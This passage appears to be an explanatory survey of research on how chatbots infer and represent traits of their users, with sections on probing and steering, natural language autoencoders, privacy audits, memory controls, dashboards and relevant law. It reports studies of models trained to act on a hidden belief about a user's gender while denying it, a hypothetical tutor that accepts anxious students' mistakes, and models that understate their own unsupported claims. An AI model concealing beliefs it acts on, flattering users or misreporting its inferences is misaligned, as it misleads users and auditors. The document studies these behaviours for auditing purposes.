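Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices for 13 traits on about 50,000 texts, roughly half of them real conversations and half prompts written to test a model's safeguards. The vector is 32 times smaller than the activation, but probes could read the model's answers from it almost as well as from the activation. The vector was also much better for steering. The table shows how often an edit flipped the model's answer about a trait, with each method used at the strength that worked best for it.

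| Model | Edit through the vector | Edit to the full activation | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Replacing B with a random matrix usually made steering worse, even with the same vector. The method therefore learns where to write the information as well as what to write.

In Llama, an edit aimed at one trait also flipped the answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time on average. Some spillover is reasonable, since a user's income can be evidence of their education. But when an edit aimed at income changes the model's advice, the cause may be a change in another trait.

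The comparison with ordinary steering also favours the new method somewhat, because its vector was trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions and then tested on the same kind of question. For free text, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as an edit that changes a story's main character, but don't report how often such edits work. They also found that a model's inference about whether a user means harm affects whether it refuses a request. However, they get their targets by asking the model directly, and Choi and colleagues found that a model's answer about a user's gender can differ from the gender its other answers imply.

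Holmov and colleagues argue that researchers should study user models in natural conversations. They trained ordinary probes on messages that began with a stated trait, such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated request. For Llama, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the messages with stated traits.

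This seems to contradict the study in which probes trained on stated traits worked well on names and occupations. The training data may explain part of the difference. Holmov and colleagues used only four phrasings for each value of a trait, and used them in both training and testing. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising a familiar sentence, which Garg's floor is designed to expose. The other study varied its wording more and added the misleading neighbours. Its tests were also easier in one respect, because a name is a single strong cue, whereas an ordinary conversation may contain only scattered weak ones. Probes trained on stated traits can evidently carry over to other clear cues, but we have little reason to trust them on everyday chats without a separate test.

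In all three models, most of the user vector is the same for everyone and represents a default user. Probes classify this default as a European man with a middle income, no political leaning and no harmful intent, but their confidence is high only for the lack of harmful intent. The default fits the earlier finding that Llama 3.2 3B initially represents users as male.

The differences between users are also arranged similarly across models, with an average similarity of 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical layouts and unrelated ones score about 0.01. Holmov and colleagues used this similarity to translate vectors between models with a single rotation. They tested the translation on conversations in which two models had reached different conclusions about the user. After the translation, the second model's probes returned the first model's conclusion 53% to 54% of the time, compared with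 30% after a random rotation. The test did not measure how the second model behaves. All three models have only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger models may be less alike.

### Descriptions that need no question

Probes, decoders and belief self-distillation all require someone to decide which traits to look for. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in words without needing a specific question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and used it on several Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

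It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a text z of a few short passages. The second sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activation, giving ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The second model learns directly from its reconstruction errors, and the first learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. By the end of training, the error is 60% to 80% lower than if the second model always guessed the average activation. Because some error remains, the text may omit information about the user.

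This goal doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the two models communicated in garbled language. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. When they later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, the reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie in the plain meaning of the text rather than in a hidden code.

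The descriptions mention user traits that the conversation implies, such as gender and occupation, and they became more accurate on tests of these traits during training. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model that only read the conversation would probably do well on the same tests. The scores can therefore show that training improved the method, but not that it found anything beyond what can be inferred from the conversation.

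Better evidence about user models comes from a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker even before "vodka" appeared, and it still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different foreign language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other.

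This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the users' messages in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found this error. The model had apparently learned to detect faint signs of a user's "real" language. A researcher working from a list of standard traits would probably not have thought to test for this.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce the number. For example, one description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Repeated suggestions that a user is not a native English speaker therefore deserve some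 trust, while a single mention of the user's home town deserves very little. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text, and errors in claims about what the model assumes may be harder to detect.

A description can still be better evidence than an answer, because asking a decoder whether the model represents the user as Russian suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering versions of their tool, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 points in either direction, and the decoders sometimes produced made-up explanations in very confident language. Choi and colleagues reduce the effect of wording by averaging over several wordings and orders of the options.

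Researchers can also steer the model by editing a description of its activations. They turn the original and edited descriptions back into activations and add the difference to the model's own. When they changed the description of a half-finished poem from one about a rabbit to one about a mouse, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. In principle, someone could change "Russian" to "Spanish" in the same way and see whether the reply changes language.

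The method produces about 500 tokens of text for every activation, so describing every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. For longer conversations, someone has to choose which parts to examine and may miss the part that matters. A linear probe needs only one sum per trait, so it can run on every token.

### Models with a planted belief

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary chatbot assumes about a user, so the results of these methods can't be checked against a known answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, to assume that the user was a woman or a man. The training used 500 questions about health, lifestyle and other topics, with answers that always suited the assumed gender. They also trained the models to deny knowing the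 user's gender. When asked directly, the models said they had no information about it, but they did about as well on questions that depend on gender as an ordinary model that had been told the user's gender.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and guessed the gender. On everyday questions, it guessed better when it saw information from the model's activations as well as the model's answer. The same kind of information from the original Gemma did not help, so the signal came from the planted belief rather than from the questions.

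When the auditor asked about gender directly, the methods that worked best didn't use the model's internals. One was to write the beginning of a confession and let the model complete it. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to hide the user's gender only when writing as the assistant. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time. Reading the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its belief about the user's gender, so the belief may be missing from the activations at that moment. An auditor would therefore do better to read the activations while the model is recommending clothes than while it is denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

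Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested more general decoders on the same models. These decoders were trained on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, simple classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. None of the examples came from a model with a planted secret, but the decoders identified the user's gender more accurately than the earlier internal methods.

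Much simpler tools may match trained decoders. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, with their surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, a language model looks up the most similar stored ones, proposes a theme their texts share, removes that theme from the activation and searches again. Without any training, this method matched or beat trained decoders on several tasks, including discovering hidden information. Such a search could serve as a baseline for decoders, much as word counts do for probes. A decoder that does no better may rely mostly on similarity to its training examples.

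A method that finds a planted belief can detect at least one real belief that a model acts on but doesn't disclose. Three features of the test made this belief easier to find than one in an ordinary user model. First, the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and had only two options, so guessing would succeed half the time. Second, training had built the same belief into the weights for every conversation, whereas a chatbot ordinarily has to infer each user's gender from the conversation. Third, the belief came from short, narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. In an early draft of the study, internal methods did unrealistically well at finding a different secret, a hidden word, until Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. They expect that beliefs that arise in normal training may be more spread out and harder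 to find.

Failure would not prove much either, since a method can miss a belief if it is applied to the wrong layer or at the wrong moment. In a harder test, researchers could plant a rule instead of a fact, for example by training a model to treat users who like red as gullible and to deny doing so. The auditor would not know which trait to look for, and some of the models would have no planted rule, so that the researchers could also count false alarms.

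## How user models could be audited and who could inspect them

An auditor who examines a working chatbot has no planted belief to check the results against. Even if the auditor finds an assumption about the user, the model may never act on it, or may act on it in a way that helps. No established procedure covers the whole problem, but auditors could build one from existing methods by asking five questions.

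| Question | Access needed | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system store? | An ordinary account, or ideally the company's records | Give it unusual facts about an invented user, then try to get them back | It keeps facts that the user can't see or has deleted |
| What does it infer? | A chat window for revealed beliefs, activations for probes and decoders | Vary the cues and compare what the model assumes | It infers a sensitive trait that the product has no use for |
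| Does the inference change its behaviour? | Control of the prompt and memory, activations for steering | Change only the cue, the memory or the activations | Answers change although the trait doesn't change the right answer |
| Does the change harm or steer the user? | Known right answers, expert judges or real users | Score the answers by what serves the user | One kind of user gets worse advice, or advice they would not endorse if fully informed |
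| Does the effect grow? | Many sessions, with memory on and off | Repeat the earlier tests over time | The gap between users widens |

An assistant that stores nothing about a user can still infer a trait within one conversation, so an audit that checks only stored data is incomplete.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested what five commercial assistants store about users. They invented two people with 83 kinds of personal detail, revealed the details to the assistants in conversation, and later asked for them back. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess. *MemAudit* (2026) also uses synthetic users whose true profiles the auditor knows, but these users are all based in the US, and the simulated conversations leave out much of what real users do.

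*ConMem* (2026) addresses the third question by comparing a model's answers to the same prompt with and without a particular memory. Another model then checks whether the memory changed the answer and labels the effect as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. A memory that is wrong or applied too broadly counts as risky. But a flattering answer can draw on an accurate memory, so an auditor looking for flattery also needs questions with known right answers. For traits that no memory records, the auditor can send the same question from users who differ in one cue, as in the paired-identity tests.

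*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) reports a small pilot in which twelve models each kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine models added inferred attributes at a steady rate, typically 5 to 15 per round. The five that accumulated them fastest removed at most 5% of their earlier inferences. The pilot used only two invented users and told the models to preserve earlier entries, so its figures are not reliable estimates of how models usually behave. It does show that an auditor should count both the inferences in a profile and how often new evidence leads the model to remove an old one.

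### A tutor that may agree too much with anxious students

Suppose a school suspects that its AI mathematics tutor accepts wrong answers from anxious students to avoid upsetting them. An auditor writes 1,500 problems in which a student proposes a wrong solution. Each problem has two versions that differ only in the opening line, in which the student is either worried sick about Friday's exam or revising for it. The tutor fails an item if it doesn't point out the mistake.

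The auditor decides in advance that a gap of 3 percentage points would matter. If the tutor accepts about 8% of wrong answers from calm students, 1,500 problems per version give about an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The auditor also includes problems with correct solutions, because a tutor could avoid accepting mistakes by rejecting everything.

The auditor first checks the profile stored in the tutor's memory for notes such as "needs reassurance", then runs the main test with memory off. To see what the tutor infers from the conversation, the auditor asks it to draft a note to the student's teacher. If the note describes the student as nervous only in the anxious version, the tutor has at least picked up the cue. A probe on the tutor's activations can check this without the extra request, which might itself prompt the inference.

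The next table gives invented results for the third question.

| Version | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Calm student | 8% |
| Anxious student | 20% |
| Anxious student, activations steered towards "calm" | 11% |
| Anxious student, random edit of the same size | 19% |

The gap is 12 points, far above the threshold. Steering removes 9 of them and a random edit only 1, so most of the gap seems to depend on what the model represents about the student. The remaining 3 points could come from the wording or from an incomplete edit. The auditor should also check whether the edit changed other traits, such as the student's apparent age, since Holmov and colleagues found that edits to one trait often change others.

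An outside auditor without access to activations would have only the first two rows. These would be enough to show that anxious students get worse feedback, but not whether the tutor inferred anxiety or just reacted to the words "worried sick". Testing several other ways of expressing anxiety would help distinguish these explanations.

Using gentler wording with anxious students would be fine, but accepting their mistakes would be a concern, because a student's mood doesn't change the answer to an equation. The school might reply that correction makes anxious students give up. It could test this by randomly assigning real students to the current tutor or to one that corrects every mistake kindly, then comparing their exam results and how many stop using the tutor. Simulated students can't settle this question, because their reactions depend on how the auditor designed them.

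Finally, the auditor runs ten sessions with memory on and ten with it off. If the gap grows from 12 to 21 points with memory but stays at 12 without, the stored profile is probably making the problem worse. The auditor can then delete the note about reassurance and test again. The auditor also has to repeat the audit after each update, because training the tutor on students' ratings could widen the gap even for students with no stored profile.

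### What outsiders can work out

Someone who can't see an assistant's memory can still learn about its user from the assistant's choices. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that deal with other people on a user's behalf. An outsider, such as a caterer or a colleague, can send only ordinary requests, can't ask what the assistant remembers, and can't access the user's account. If the assistant keeps choosing vegetarian food when nobody has mentioned a diet, the outsider can guess that the user is vegetarian.

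The method recovered the hidden information with an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best of seven earlier methods. It also worked on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, where it scored 0.50 with at most three requests and the best alternative scored 0.18. All the users were synthetic. The researchers tested only 20 facts on each commercial service, after confirming that the service had kept them. The 0.50 score therefore measures how well an outsider can recover a retained fact, not how much the service would reveal about a person.

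Protection made the assistants less useful. Two defences that screened each reply separately still left about 65% and 90% of the original recovery after 16 follow-up requests, because individually harmless replies became revealing when combined. A stricter defence compared each choice with the one the assistant would have made without personal information, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It lowered the average F1 score to 0.19, but in all four benchmarks it performed worse on the users' tasks than the weaker of the other two defences. No setting that Li and colleagues tried prevented recovery entirely while keeping the assistant as useful as before. Choices that suit a user can also reveal personal information, as when an assistant chooses vegetarian food for a vegetarian.

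The same approach could help an independent auditor check a company's claims about what information its assistant uses. But the approach mainly tests information the system has stored, and doesn't show what the underlying model newly infers from a conversation.

An assistant can also disclose stored facts outright. When Jarin and colleagues had Gemini write and send e-mails, it disclosed the stored detail they were testing for in 32% of cases, even though the conversation had not mentioned it. The details included family members' names and health problems.

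*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes LMP2, or Language Model Privacy Probe, a tool that lets people check what a model associates with their name. The user enters their full name and some facts about themselves, such as where they live. The tool cuts each fact to its first two characters and mixes these with 20 random pairs of characters. It then asks the model to complete sentences ending in each pair, such as "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", in up to five wordings. With one true answer and five wordings, each fact takes 105 requests. The tool compares the completions with those it gets when "this person" replaces the name, and shows the user the most likely answers and how consistently the model gave them.

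In tests with 303 EU residents, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 of 50 features, including gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%) and eye colour (74%). Its average accuracy was 45%. The 83% for sexual orientation may be no better than always guessing heterosexual, since most people are. The two true characters are also a hint, since "bl" suggests blue eyes and most random pairs suggest no eye colour. The comparison with "this person" may not fully remove this advantage.

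Accuracy averaged 50% for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for the others. Much of what the tool finds may therefore be inferred from the name rather than memorised. Staufer and colleagues stress that you can't tell from the output alone whether a model memorised a detail, inferred it or guessed correctly by luck. The tool also doesn't show what a chatbot would infer about the same person during a conversation. People may also avoid the most important checks. Participants in an earlier survey worried most about phone numbers and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested either.

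### What companies let users see

Most large assistants have a memory page or at least let users delete memories. Jarin and colleagues compared three ways for users to find out what their assistant has stored. The table shows the share of the 83 details that each method revealed, with memory on and chat history off.

| Assistant | Memory page | Asking what it remembers | Asking about each detail |
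|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page. Only Claude's page showed as much as specific questions did. To ask such questions, a user would have to guess what the assistant knows.

Deleting everything didn't always work. ChatGPT still revealed the detail in 27% of answers to specific questions, Copilot in 24% and Replika in 13%, compared with less than 1% for Claude and none for Gemini. When the researchers repeated the test with accounts that had received the details in pasted text containing words like "remember", Copilot's rate was 2% and Gemini's was 8%. It is hard to rank the companies because the rates differed this much between tests and the researchers used only two invented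 people. Delays in deletion may explain some of the leakage. OpenAI says that if a user stops ChatGPT from drawing on past chats, the information it remembered from them is scheduled for deletion within 30 days.

The researchers collected these results in June and July 2026, and the controls have changed since. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that in November Google began to offer a summary of what Gemini remembers, which users can correct or delete. The summary is officially available to adults in the US with a paid plan. ChatGPT's newer memory builds a profile of the user automatically. According to Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the profile can include things the user never typed, and OpenAI acknowledges that users can't see all of it.

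Memory pages show a model's inferences about a user only if the software has saved them. If ChatGPT saves a note that someone fears failure, that person can read and delete it. But the page may show nothing if the model infers the same fear from the current conversation and becomes more encouraging in response. Deleting the note doesn't stop the model from making the inference again.

### Dashboards that show the model's assumptions

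In *The System Model and the User Model* (2023), Viégas and Wattenberg proposed displaying a chatbot's unwritten assumptions about its user next to the conversation. Their *Dashboards for AI* (2025) develops the idea with an example from Portuguese, in which speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. ChatGPT addressed one user as a man, even when helping to choose formal clothes, but switched to the feminine form when the user mentioned wearing a dress. In English, the assumption would probably have gone unnoticed. A display could show it in any language and alert the user if it suddenly changed.

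Viégas and Wattenberg compare a display of the user model to the gauges in a car, but a user model is more sensitive information than a fuel level. A programmer may not want to see that the system rates them as a beginner. The display could also help someone manipulate the system by showing which messages bring it closer to a harmful state. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a speedometer may tempt people to drive fast but still makes driving safer overall. This comparison is weaker where the display would show users exactly how to look trustworthy.

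Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) tested TalkTuner, a dashboard that uses probes to show people a chatbot's estimates of them and lets them change those estimates, with 19 participants. Participants valued seeing the estimates and felt more in control. Some trusted the chatbot more because its assumptions were visible, while others trusted it less once they saw stereotypes in its answers. Some were uncomfortable being profiled at all. The estimates were also less accurate for women.

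A dashboard works if people trust the chatbot less when it is wrong about them and more when it is right, so lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result. An average trust rating doesn't measure this. The sample was also too small and unrepresentative to show how the public would react.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to rate inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Each person chose six inferences and the software added six that it flagged as sensitive, which gave 215 ratings. People were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.8 for those they found neither.

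People rated 23 of the 166 inferences they considered accurate as not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Comfort ratings also varied with who would use an inference. They averaged 3.8 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.6 if advertisers used it, and 2.3 if outside apps used it to act on the person's behalf.

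These reactions suggest that a single switch for "personalisation" is too crude, because someone may want to correct one inference, keep another private, and stop the system from drawing a third. However, a separate tool generated the study's inferences from exported chats, so participants were judging what a model could infer rather than what ChatGPT had inferred or used. Nearly all of them also used language models every day, and people who avoid chatbots for privacy reasons might react very differently.

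### What the law covers

Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this can include opinions and assessments, so a stored note that a student is anxious counts even if it is wrong. The student can also ask the company to correct or erase it. The right to move data to another service covers only data that the person provided.

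The right of access works in practice for stored records. Dash and colleagues studied the ChatGPT memories of 80 people who had obtained their histories through access requests. More than half had memories containing data that the GDPR treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless asked.

It is less clear whether a model's weights contain personal data. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner thinks they do not, because training turns text into abstract numbers that no longer refer to specific people. Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) argues that an association in the weights is personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone could recover it by means reasonably likely to be used. The European Data Protection Board, which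 brings together the national regulators, took a position between these in December 2024, concluding that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous (PPC Land, *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think*, 2026). The answer therefore depends on the model.

That dispute concerns what a model learned in training. An inference held only in activations is easier to connect to a person because it arises in a conversation on that person's account, so it could meet the GDPR's definition of personal data while the company is processing it. But the company normally discards the activations soon afterwards, so there may be nothing left to hand over when a request arrives. The regulation also doesn't clearly require a company to build a probe that would make the activations readable. However, if the company already runs a probe and records that a user is "probably anxious",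 that record is ordinary personal data.

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when they are used to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, abilities and similar characteristics. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask for inferences that a business generated internally, though the business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. The right to delete is narrower because it applies only to information collected from the consumer. Since 2025, the law has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This provision covers model weights more clearly than the GDPR does, but it doesn't mention temporary activations. It applies most clearly to inferences that a chatbot would state if asked, and less clearly to those that only affect its tone or advice.

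The EU's AI Act restricts what a system does rather than what it stores. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A harmful effect can be enough, even if there was no harmful aim. Because the bans concern conduct, they can apply to a system that exploits an inference held only in its activations, although someone would still have to prove what the system did.

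Article 5's requirement of significant harm excludes most of the effects that researchers have measured. A tutor that lets some mistakes pass probably wouldn't meet it. Exam nerves are not a listed vulnerability, although a student's young age could be. Article 5 also bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a tutor that infers anxiety from typed messages.

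The bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. No widely reported case has yet applied the bans to a chatbot's model of its user. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million under privacy law because it lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had inadequate age checks. The authority didn't have to show that Replika had manipulated anyone.

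### When the inspection causes problems of its own

A tool that reads what a model has inferred about someone can also be used to profile that person. Holmov and colleagues trained their method to read how much a user trusts AI, among other traits. An auditor could use this to check whether a chatbot exploits trusting users, but a dishonest company could use it to find those users. Even LMP2 has to send the user's name and the first characters of their answers to the company that runs the model.

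Auditors can avoid much of this risk by testing with invented users, as Jarin and colleagues did. When they need real people, they can limit the traits they read and keep the results on the person's device. Monteiro and colleagues kept the inferences inside the study's web application unless a participant chose to share one. A permanent dashboard is harder to justify because it profiles every user who turns it on. At a minimum, it should not store its readings, and the company should not use them for anything else.

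Displayed beliefs can also be wrong, either because the model misjudged the user or because the display misrepresents the model's beliefs. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for things like a gift suggestion or a description of the person's flat. Another model judged between 35% and 49% of the resulting claims about the person to be stereotyped or invented. These claims weren't necessarily false, since the judge counted even a correct guess as unsupported. Some tasks also invited invention, such as describing a flat from three facts about the person living there. The rate was 59% for that task and 27% for gifts.

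The models' checks of their own claims were misleading. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% as unsupported. Across the 12 models, those that flagged the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, although with so few models this pattern is uncertain. A model's own description of its user model is therefore a poor basis for a dashboard. A better display would link each inference to the messages behind it, as the tool in Monteiro and colleagues' study did, and show how often similar readings had predicted the model's behaviour in tests. It could also leave out traits that it reads inaccurately.

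Correcting a model's displayed belief about a user may change the display much more than the model's behaviour, as the single-layer edits by Choi and colleagues did. Training a model to deny such a belief can have the same result, as with the Gemma models that concealed the user's gender. In both cases, the user would see a correction that had little effect on the model's advice.

The remedy is to repeat the behavioural test after every correction. If a student changes the tutor's dashboard to say they are not anxious, the tutor should then accept their wrong answers no more often than a calm student's. If it still accepts 18% of them, the control doesn't work, even if the dashboard shows the correction.
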